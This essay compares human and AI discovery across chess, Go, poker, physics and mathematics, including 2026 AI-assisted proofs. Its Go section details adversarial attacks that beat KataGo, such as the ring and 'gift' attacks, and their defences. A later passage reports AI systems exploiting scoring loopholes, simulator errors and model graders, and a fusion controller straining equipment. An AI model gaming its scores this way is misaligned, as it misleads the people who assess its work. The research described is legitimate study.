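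Chess players had begun learning from computers much earlier. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) followed more than 50,000 players through 1.6 million tournament games between 1970 and 2000. Western European players improved from 1977, when they could first buy chess computers. Players in the Soviet Union had to wait until the Iron Curtain fell in 1989, when they began to catch up.

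Much else changed in 1989, but other evidence also suggests that the computers helped players improve. The early machines were more useful as opponents when the human played White, and players improved more with White than with Black. Only players weaker than the machines of the day gained, and those with few tournaments nearby gained the most. Players with access to chess computers were also worse at exploiting an opponent's blunders, presumably because the machines didn't make the careless mistakes that tired people do.

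None of these gains required new ideas. The first chess computers played at best like amateurs, and grandmasters could learn no theory from them, but weaker players could practise against them at any time. Some of the improvement in Go after 2016 may likewise come from always having a strong opponent available and being able to check every game afterwards, rather than from ideas that professionals had missed.

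Since ratings are relative, they can't show whether chess players as a whole have improved. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) examines how often players with given ratings win, lose and draw in classical chess. Since the Covid pandemic, players' results have resembled those of higher-rated players before it, with a larger shift at lower ratings. Ben-Moshe and Genesove think this is consistent with players at all levels adopting new technology. But ratings may also have fallen behind players' real strength while the pandemic interrupted tournaments.

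Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta asked more directly whether AlphaZero gave people new ideas. In their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), they treat its arrival as an outside shock and claim the first causal evidence that a self-taught program affects how people produce ideas. Grandmasters already had superhuman engines, so if their play changed after AlphaZero appeared, the cause is more likely to be its style than access to a stronger player. However, Leela Chess Zero soon brought similar play to home computers, so it may be hard to tell whether people learned from AlphaZero's published games or from their own engines.

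Their claim is consistent with the lack of a clear break in chess skill. Grandmasters may have adopted AlphaZero's ideas without getting much stronger, if those ideas were only about as good as the ones they replaced.

### Forty years or two

Chess engines took decades to go from amateur to superhuman, and players could absorb each advance before the next one came. Go professionals had no program worth imitating in 2015, but about two years later they could study with one stronger than any of them. If players of both games had learned the same amount, over forty years in chess and two in Go, the average yearly improvement would be twenty times larger in Go. We would therefore expect the sharper break in Go even if board size made no difference.

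To compare the games fairly, researchers would have to measure the total change in each, from the last years without useful engines to the present. For chess this means starting before 1977, not with AlphaZero. A comparison that long would also include improvements that had nothing to do with engines, such as better books, game databases and more professional training.

They would also need a common unit. Centipawns don't convert into percentage points of winning probability, and even winning probabilities mean different things in chess and Go, because a chess player can often make a small mistake and still draw. Novelty is also hard to compare, because Go games leave known sequences much sooner.

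Comparing Go on two board sizes would avoid most of these problems, because the players, rules and unit of measurement would be the same. If board size matters, professionals should have changed their play more on the full board than on the 9 by 9 board. But they play few serious games on the small board. Programs also became good at it several years before AlphaGo, so the timing would still differ somewhat between the two boards.

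## Weaknesses of superhuman Go programs: what the machines miss

Studies of human Go often use KataGo's evaluations as the standard. KataGo is far stronger than any professional, but in some positions it can't find the right move even though a beginner can. Programs, like people, can miss plans when the strategy space is large.

### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, searched for such blind spots by training a second program purely to beat KataGo. The attacker trained against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of by self-play, and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the weights. Because the attacker started from random play, the researchers first matched it with early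 versions of KataGo. As it began to win, they moved on to later versions and then gave KataGo more search.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass while a few of the attacker's stones remained uncaptured in KataGo's territory. Under the strict scoring rules for computer Go, that territory then didn't count. The attacker won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo played without search, but these wins are weak evidence of how well KataGo understands the board. The researchers blocked this strategy by forbidding KataGo to pass early, then trained a new attacker.

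The second attacker won by capturing large groups. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. It won less often as KataGo's search made more visits per move, where each visit usually evaluates one more position. The researchers estimate that KataGo is superhuman above roughly 128 visits. The attacker won every game when KataGo played without search, 97% of games at 4,096 visits, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each. At ten million visits, a single move can take over an hour on a high-end home computer.

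The attacker is otherwise a poor player. A novice on the research team beat it, and the Go server KGS ranked it around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, after more than 2,300 games. So KataGo beats professionals, professionals would easily beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. In a game with a spinning-top structure, such cycles should become rare near the highest level of skill.

### Why a ring of stones misleads KataGo

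The attacker first places a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside, often while KataGo plays elsewhere. With enemy stones both inside and outside, the ring starts to run out of liberties, the empty points that an opponent must fill to capture it.

KataGo can usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, it could have escaped until the attacker played move 189, and they think someone who had played for a few months might have found the way out. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of such a game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the estimate can stay high for many moves after the ring can no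 longer be saved.

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, has suggested that the network rates a ring of stones as very safe because it counts the same liberties repeatedly. The network seems to evaluate a group by passing information along its stones. In a ring, the information returns to where it started, and the network can't detect the repetition.

To test whether the loop matters, the researchers broke it by changing one or two stones while keeping the score, the liberties and the best moves almost the same. KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. Some of the network's activations also changed, most clearly in a few parts of its 26th layer. The loop is therefore a cause of the misjudgement, but the test doesn't establish that double counting is the mechanism.

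More search helps KataGo but doesn't fully protect it. The researchers took ten positions where KataGo had lost to an earlier attacker after searching 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. But in five positions from games it lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion. The attacker had learned to set longer traps. On average, 6.4 moves passed between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture in games against the weaker search, and 8.4 in games against the stronger one.

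### A person carries out the same plan

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and used its plan without computer help during play. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a version of KataGo that other people ran. He also beat that bot after giving it nine handicap stones, a head start of roughly 119 points if each stone after the second is worth 14. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another open Go program, at 100,000 visits each. A contributor to the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* mentions that a 5-kyu player, an ordinary amateur, had also reported beating KataGo this way.

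People could understand and reuse the plan once a machine had found it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although players had been studying with KataGo since 2019. Rings are rare in normal games, so people had little reason to examine them, and Go's strategy space is so large that human players had missed the plan too.

The attacker did much worse against other programs. Without further training, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, partly because it still used KataGo's network to predict their moves. People could adapt, and have used the ring to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Fine Art and Sai. These programs evidently share the general weakness, though a particular sequence of moves that beats one may fail against another.

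### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022. At first only 0.08% of its training games started from these positions, and later a few tenths of a percent did. The original attacker soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others by training new attackers.

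Their second defence was to train KataGo against the latest attacker, then train the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeat this nine times. For the third, they used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network, the kind that KataGo and most Go programs use. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, which might explain why it loses track of a ring, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained the transformer by self-play until it could compete with top professionals, and it won two of three games against professionals.

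| Version of the program attacked | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 97% | 72% (10 million visits) |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | 47% | 17.5% (100,000 visits) |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | 65% | 27% (65,536 visits) |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on rings | 75% | 56% (65,536 visits) |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 59% | 42% (65,536 visits) |
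| Vision transformer | – | 78% (65,536 visits) |

Each version of KataGo faced a different attacker, so the increase from 47% to 75% doesn't mean that its defence got worse. The researchers had stopped training the May 2023 attacker early to meet a conference deadline.

Every attack in the table uses a ring, but the attackers varied its size, its place on the board and the shape of the group inside. Tseng and colleagues say that a person who knows how to stop one version can almost certainly stop them all, but KataGo's training on some rings carried over poorly to others. Pelrine used an especially large ring to beat the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. Another attack was much harder to copy and took him more than twenty attempts, even at only 512 visits.

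One new attack, called the "gift" attack, did not involve rings. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a dead group of the attacker's comes back to life. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but became much less effective as KataGo searched more.

The defences did make KataGo harder to exploit. After the arms race, a new attacker trained without seeing the intermediate versions won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against a known attack also takes relatively little computing. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took eighteen times as much as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

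Their newest target was KataGo's network of May 2024, so these results leave the robustness of its 2025 and 2026 networks open. KataGo now supports transformers, which its developers describe as generally much stronger for the same computing cost. That needn't make it safer, because the researchers' own transformer became easier to exploit as it grew stronger. (In 2026 the top South Korean professional Shin Jin-seo reportedly beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, but apparently by playing well rather than by using a ring.)

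### Positions that chess engines misjudge

In chess, the best-known blind spot of engines is the fortress, a blocked position in which the side with fewer pieces can't lose because the opponent can't break through. Engines have often rated the stronger side as winning in such positions. In 2017 the Penrose Institute published a position where Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against four white pawns. Black's queen and rooks are shut in, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. People can see this once they notice the square colours, but engines of the time rated Black as winning.

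Engines can also miss a win. *Chess AI* (2021) tests Stockfish 14 on Plaskett's Puzzle, a position where White can force checkmate. At a search depth of 30, Stockfish rated Black ahead by 2.84 pawns. In a corrected version of the puzzle, the mate is 30 single moves deep, but Stockfish found it only at a nominal depth of 37. It searches moves that look bad at first less thoroughly, so it doesn't examine every line to the stated depth.

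Some past errors have disappeared as engines improved. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) re-examines positions that Stockfish 8 misjudged in its games against AlphaZero. In one of them, Stockfish 11 rated the problem as slight, whereas Stockfish 12, the first version with a neural network, rated it as serious.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) looks for mistakes without relying on a stronger engine. If a player has only one legal move, for instance, the estimate of who is winning should be the same before and after it. Leela Chess Zero sometimes fails such tests. The paper also tests Stockfish, but the two engines score positions so differently that their error sizes can't be compared directly. A contradiction shows that at least one of the two evaluations is wrong, but it doesn't show that an opponent could steer a game into that position.

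None of these cases matches the attack on KataGo, in which a weak player reliably reaches the misjudged positions and wins. No comparable attack on Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero seems to be well known. Wang and colleagues left other games to future work and noted that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable.

### Are chess engines sounder?

If chess engines are sounder than Go programs, chess's smaller strategy space could be the reason. The original ring attack won only on boards of at least 12 by 12, and the later ones needed at least 11 by 11. An 11 by 11 board has up to 3^121, or about 5 × 10^57, arrangements of stones, far more than chess has positions. But the attacks may have failed on smaller boards for other reasons. An attacker needs room on the board for a ring, a group inside it and a wall around it, which has no parallel in chess. The original attacker had also played only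 3% of its training games on 11 by 11 boards, compared with 35% on the full board.

Deeper search is another possible reason, and it depends partly on the number of legal moves. Suppose a trap takes eight single moves to work, about as long as the ones that beat KataGo at ten million visits. With b legal moves per turn, alpha-beta search has to examine about b^4 positions to cover the whole trap in the best case. If b is 35, that is 1.5 million positions, which Stockfish can search in less than a second on an ordinary computer. If b is 250, it is 3.9 billion. The comparison is rough, since KataGo searches differently and a late Go position has fewer legal moves, but it suggests that a chess engine should detect a short trap much sooner. Search offers less protection against a fortress, where nothing decisive happens at any search depth.

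Fewer people may also have tried to find such attacks on chess engines. Millions of games between rival engines test each one against strong opponents, but not against a weak one trained to exploit it. KataGo had been public for about three years before researchers found the ring attack. An attacker trained only to win might overlook fortresses, because a fortress usually gives the weaker side a draw.

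Search probably makes chess engines safer from short traps. It will remain unclear whether they are sounder overall until someone puts similar effort into training an attacker against them, preferably one that also gets credit for draws.

### Strength, coverage and the size of the board

A program can be far stronger than people on average and still leave much of the space unexplored. Its rating reflects results against the opponents it usually meets, and self-play trains it mostly on positions that arise in games between copies of itself. If both copies evaluate a ring of stones as safe and neither attacks it, their games give little evidence for changing that evaluation. An expert can therefore learn a great deal from KataGo's openings even though KataGo misses a capture that a novice can see.

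It is harder to say how much of this is due to Go's size. The ring attack also beat the vision transformer, so convolutional networks can't be the only cause. KataGo's developer confirmed that it was a ring attack in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post about research by Tseng and colleagues. The researchers suspect the cause is self-play training or a broader limitation of neural networks.

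The researchers also built a ring position on an 11 by 11 board in which Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 1.7%. So the transformer makes the same error on a board size where their attack did not beat it. A larger board may give an opponent more room to exploit the error without causing it.

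People can deal with rings on the full board, but they didn't find the plan by themselves. The attacker that found it trained for the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor. Other weaknesses may be too rare for people to find by chance and take too much computation for today's attackers to discover, so we can't judge from the known attacks how much of Go the programs have missed.

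## Beyond board games: poker, science and mathematics

In chess and Go, both players can see the whole board, and the rules define exactly which moves are legal. If superhuman systems find more in larger and more open spaces, their discoveries should surprise experts more in fields without those limits. Poker players can't see all the cards, laboratory scientists use equipment that no set of rules describes completely, and a mathematical proof can be any length.

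### Poker: a bet that good players avoided

In Texas hold'em, each player has two hidden cards, and all players share five face-up cards. Players bet over several rounds, and anyone who won't match a bet gives up the pot. In the no-limit version, players can bet all their chips on any turn. The two-player version that the program Libratus played in 2017 has about 10^161 decision points, far more than the number of positions in chess but fewer than in Go.

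Libratus beat top professionals by a margin that many players had thought impossible. Dharna and colleagues quote an interview with Noam Brown, one of its developers. The professionals lost even though the team gave them a log each evening of every hand Libratus had held that day. Players normally see only about a third of an opponent's hands. Brown thinks the match showed players that poker had much more room for better play than they had believed.

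Libratus often made "overbets", bets larger than the pot. With $100 in the pot, people usually bet between $25 and $100, or occasionally $150. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Good players had mostly overlooked overbets because they associated them with bad players who go all-in for no reason. According to Brown, the professionals left the match saying they would overbet more, and the strategy has since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

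A simplified game shows why overbets can work. Suppose that you hold either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and your opponent's hand beats only the worthless ones. You bet B into a pot of P. Your opponent risks B to win P + B, so calling breaks even if a share B/(P + 2B) of your bets are bluffs. If you bluff exactly that often, your opponent does no better by calling than by folding, so on average each bet earns you the pot. If you hold the unbeatable hand a fraction v of the time, your average winnings are

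v × P × (1 + B/(P + B)).

A larger bet wins more on average because it lets you bluff more often. With v at 30%, a bet of half the pot wins 40% of the pot on average, a bet of the whole pot wins 45%, and a bet of a hundred times the pot wins almost 60%. In real poker, your opponent may also hold an unbeatable hand, which makes huge bets riskier, so the hard part is choosing the right hands and moments for them.

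Overbets therefore resemble the early 3-3 invasion in Go. In both cases, players knew the move but had dismissed it, and they could learn why it worked once a program kept winning with it. Game theorists had studied simplified poker games like this one long before Libratus. The evidence that professionals changed their play is weaker than in Go, though, because it comes from a developer's recollection rather than a count of bets before and after 2017.

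Players don't always adopt an idea they understand. In the board game Diplomacy, players command European powers before the First World War and reveal their moves simultaneously. Meta's program Diplodocus played a version without negotiation. As Germany, it often built up naval power and left its western border weak. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop a related program, told Dharna and colleagues that this worked because most people playing France did not attack. He copied some of Diplodocus's other habits but not this opening. He suspects it would improve his average result, but he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in.

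### An experiment that should have been impossible

In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design experiments with entangled photons, particles of light whose properties remain linked when the particles are apart. He told Dharna and colleagues that the number of dimensions measures how complex the entanglement is. If two photons are always both red or both green, the entanglement has two dimensions. If they can also both be blue, it has three.

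Krenn's program had a toolbox of standard laboratory parts, such as lasers, beam splitters and crystals that produce photon pairs. It combined parts at random and calculated the resulting quantum state. Whenever a combination produced an interesting kind of entanglement, the program added the whole setup to its toolbox as a single part it could reuse.

Krenn let the program use two crystals. He assumed that each would produce one pair of photons with three possible colours, which gives at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. A week later he found that the program had designed an experiment with ten dimensions.

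Krenn and his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, needed several days to understand how. In the program's design, either the first crystal produces all four photons or the second one does, and quantum mechanics leaves both possibilities open at once. The program had also arranged the paths so that the photons appear to have passed through both crystals. The photons' crystal of origin therefore became an additional property that could be entangled, one that Krenn hadn't counted.

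Leonard Mandel had used the same trick in a famous experiment in the early 1990s, but Krenn hadn't known about it, and nobody had connected it with complex entanglement. Once the physicists understood the idea, they could extend it to many other cases by hand. They published a paper on it, though Krenn says none of them had invented the theoretical idea.

They learned more when they counted the ways of combining the photon sources. With one, two, three and four sources, the counts were 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. The same numbers appear in graph theory as the number of ways to split all the links of a complete network into sets that each pair up every point. Physicists can now translate questions about such experiments into questions about networks. People have used this connection to make further discoveries, and several groups have confirmed some of its predictions in the laboratory.

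The program's idea was old in one area of physics, new in another and very easy to learn from. But the program was little more than a random search with a memory, so its success is weak evidence about what greater intelligence gains from a larger space. The limit of nine is more relevant, because Krenn knew the physics of every part in the toolbox and still misjudged what those parts could do together. An expert can know the rules of a domain without being able to tell what they make impossible, which is part of what Yudkowsky means by a rich domain.

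### When the space is larger than intended

AlphaZero could choose only from the legal moves that its programmers gave it. Outside such games, developers usually define a task by how they will score it, and anything that affects the score becomes part of the space that the system searches. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour, many of which involve loopholes of this kind. In some, the scoring rule rewarded the wrong thing, and in others, the developers had left a way to avoid doing the task. The systems exploited errors in simulators, physical quirks of a laboratory and the way other models graded their work.

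In one of the scientific cases, a program learned to control the magnetic coils of an experimental fusion reactor. It kept the plasma stable for two seconds, partly by using coils that engineers had installed for another purpose. The physicists agreed that this was a new control strategy but asked the team never to use it again, because it put too much strain on the machine. They had avoided these coils for a good reason, not overlooked them, and nobody had included that reason in the program's score.

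So a system can depart from human practice either because it has found something better or because it lacks a constraint that people take for granted. In Go, the final score shows which has happened, but in a reactor someone has to notice the strain. The anecdotes don't show how often either happens, because Dharna and colleagues chose them for being surprising.

### Mathematics: no limit on length, but fixed rules

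In mathematics, we can separate the effect of a larger space from the effect of uncertain rules, because the rules of proof are as definite as those of Go but there is no limit to how long a proof can be. No computable formula based on the length of a theorem's statement limits the length of its shortest proof, so nobody could ever build the equivalent of an endgame tablebase for all of mathematics.

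Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of the software, the kernel, does the checking. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so an error in one is unlikely to appear in another. Lean doesn't check whether the statement at the top of the file is the theorem that people care about, so someone still has to read the statement.

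Before such software, people could check a proof only by following it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) points out that convincing others a theorem was true usually also meant explaining why. A machine can now convince people that a theorem is true without explaining why.

How well people understand a machine's discovery depends partly on what researchers ask it to search for. DeepMind's FunSearch worked on cap sets, which are sets of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line. It searched for short programs that chose the points, rather than for the points themselves. A language model wrote the programs, and FunSearch kept and altered the best ones. The researchers noticed that one successful program treated certain coordinates as interchangeable. They restricted the search to sets with that symmetry and got the largest improvement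 in twenty years in a lower bound for cap sets. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who worked on the project, said of the programs, "When I study them, I learn something."

In May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture that experts had long believed. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than n. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes how an internal OpenAI model found arrangements with about n^(1+δ) such pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin later gave δ a value of 0.014. The extra factor, n^0.014, doubles only when n becomes about 3 × 10^21 times larger, so nobody could have discovered the faster growth by drawing examples. OpenAI sent the proof to independent mathematicians, who evidently could follow it, since they wrote a 19-page companion paper.

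### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced by a model it had not released. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that the company revised 14 more to correct problems in proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

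At the end of November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). In his blog post *After the heroes* (2026), Neal McBurnett says he downloaded the Lean proofs and checked their consistency himself, without claiming to understand them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

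Many of the manuscripts are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Another mathematician, Melissa Lee, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found that an OpenAI proof simplified his research but did not make clear why the result was true. He says in Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, that he doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof even now.

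Several mathematicians suspect that the model itself posed some of the problems, because they were too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, some of these results solve problems that people had never tried to solve, so they are weak evidence of what experts miss when they look hard.

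The better-known claims of 2026 concern questions that people had worked on for decades. The table below includes three that OpenAI announced on 26 October, as described in the early November Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

| Claim | What experts had assumed | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distances: Erdős's conjecture is false (May) | True | Independent mathematicians wrote a companion paper |
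| Navier–Stokes: a fluid can break down under an outside force (September) | Open question | Has a Lean proof, but it differs from the written one |
| Kakeya conjecture holds in every dimension (October) | Proved for up to three | OpenAI released the proof for experts to study |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false (October) | True | OpenAI released the proof for experts to study |
| Yang–Mills theory exists mathematically (October) | Physicists assumed it | OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists reviewed it |
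| Riemann hypothesis is true (November) | True | Lean and its community certified the formal proof |

If all six are correct, two overturn what experts believed and several of the others confirm it. As with checkers and Othello, people can be right about a result for decades without being able to prove it.

### Two proofs that people struggle to follow

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The prize problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says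 it "is not written for humans", though he and others believe it is correct.

A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written one. Hansen still thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two separate proofs. The source of the ideas is also unclear. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the same problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

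Mathematicians have said more about the ideas behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the zeta function, 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, extended to complex numbers s, is zero only at the negative even numbers and at points whose real part is 1/2. This limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, illustrates this with Gauss's estimate for counting primes. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 78,627. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate there can't be off by more than about 550.

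Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar theorem in a simpler setting. Stepanov constructs a polynomial that is zero many times over at each solution of an equation. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, so this limits how many solutions there can be. He uses derivatives to check for the repeated zeros, but whole numbers have no derivatives.

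Alpöge says that he found a chain of mathematical transformations to replace the derivatives, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says it "far outpaced" him near the end. He admits that he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

The resulting proof has about 17 million lines of Lean code. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. They ran several checkers on the proof and used two independent tools to confirm that it proves the library's statement of the hypothesis. The certificate covers the original hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general one. As of early December, nobody had published a complete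 human-readable account.

The method seems to extend known ideas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, as saying in March that he was fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a link between unconnected areas. Zador, who notes that he is not a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can tell. Carrying Stepanov's method over to whole numbers is a new link, but number theorists had long used the simpler setting as a guide. Ana Caraiani, a professor at Imperial College London, calls the proof largely a victory of human mathematics because it relies on structures that people built.

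Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, which won by searching further than any human could. If that is right, the proof is more remarkable for being hard to understand than for being novel. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. But Fan Hui could see the purpose of move 37 within seconds, while Maynard says no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial, says "we don't even know why the theorem is true."

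Some of the difficulty may come from the way the machine wrote the proof. Datta reports that one team has compressed it to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao calls for more effort on "proof digestion", which includes finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof". Mathematicians have had only weeks to study this proof, whereas Go professionals took months to absorb AlphaGo's openings.

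In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that the Lean code isn't a proof, because a proof has to be intelligible and give people understanding. The code can be correct even though nobody understands it, so they and the Lean groups needn't disagree about the code itself. Their objection is mainly about what mathematicians should value.

People may also have been close to a proof without AI. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians learned of a 900-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without using AI. He says it is incomplete, and others are still working through it. If he can fill the gaps, people could have proved the theorem themselves, though perhaps not by Claude's route.

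### Human text, chosen problems and no common scale

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, Claude and OpenAI's models learned from human writing, including a great deal of mathematics. If their proofs extend familiar methods, they may do so because those methods are the natural ones or because the models learned them from people. A model trained without human mathematics could help distinguish these explanations, but nobody has shown that such a model can prove comparable theorems.

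Smaller systems offer some evidence without this problem. Dharna and colleagues describe M-FOS, a method for training programs that play the same simple game against each other repeatedly. Without human examples, it rediscovered a strategy for extorting concessions from an opponent. Theorists had identified that strategy only about a decade earlier. This suggests that people and machines can converge on the same ideas, at least in a very small strategy space.

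AI has also succeeded in mathematics partly because a machine can check the results. Varoquaux (2025), in *AI super-intelligent to play Go, and math?*, argues that AI has progressed in Go and mathematics because success is easy to verify in both. A program can try millions of ideas and learn from those that pass the check. Where answers are hard to check, AI may find less even if the space is larger.

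Companies also choose which results to publish. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported solutions that cost roughly $2,000 in computing at its own prices. Willison (2026), who takes this as the cost per problem, noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. For the October release, the company says there were thousands of failures. If there were at least 2,000, the model solved at most 16% of the problems it tried. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too. A fixed list of open problems, chosen by outsiders before the attempts began, would be a fairer test.

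Mathematics also has no Elo rating, because there are no head-to-head games to calculate one from. The number of years a problem stayed open is a poor measure of its difficulty, since it depends on how many people worked on it and how hard they tried. A model that proves a famous theorem in days has clearly done something that people had failed to do, but we can't measure its lead over mathematicians and compare it with KataGo's lead over Go professionals. These results therefore can't show whether AI's lead grows with the size of the strategy space.

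### Physical limits and "hacks"

Sanders expected a general superintelligence to look familiar because it would face the same physical laws and economic pressures as everyone else. It would still need an energy industry, and its power plants would still lose heat. To improve paperclip production, it would recommend good equipment, cheap metal and economies of scale. To develop a fusion reactor, it would start from known ways of confining plasma, run imperfect simulations and choose experiments to improve them.

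Sometimes a physical law leaves very little room for improvement. A heat engine that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and releases it at T₂, both measured from absolute zero, can turn at most 1 − T₂/T₁ of that heat into work. With steam at 600 °C and cooling water at 27 °C, the limit is about 66%. The best steam plants already turn nearly half their heat into work, so at those temperatures no design could increase the work they get from the same heat by much more than 40%.

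One participant in the forum thread replied that chess is misleading here. If AlphaZero didn't win by "hacking", that is presumably because chess has no hacks, but the physical world has them. Living things are built out of nanotechnology, even though people often say nanotechnology would violate physics. A system with the goal of making paperclips would have no reason to ignore such methods and use only ordinary factories.

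Both sides accept known physics but disagree about how much it rules out. Bacteria can copy themselves from simple chemicals in under an hour, which no factory can do, so physics allows production methods very different from ours. But this doesn't show that a superintelligence could design such methods quickly, since evolution needed billions of years of trials. Cells are also familiar to us, so a machine that imitated them might not be as alien as the reply suggests.

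Krenn's experiment gives some support to each side. The program found a way past a limit that an expert had thought absolute, which is a small hack in this sense. But it used standard equipment, and physicists understood the solution within days, as Sanders would expect.

Some limits are also less certain than others. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is roughly the conjecture that the time needed to solve one kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with its number of unknowns. Computer scientists treated it as a likely limit on every possible algorithm, and OpenAI now claims to have disproved it. Conservation of energy has survived far more testing, so an argument based on it is much safer than one based on what experts expect to be impossible.

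Yudkowsky sees the Riemann proof as a warning. In a post that Understanding AI quotes, he calls the problem "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The same article suggests that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Alpöge and Claude could test each step with software, and AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself. But testing a new reactor or factory requires building it, so even a system that could imagine many physical hacks might have to wait a long time to learn which work.
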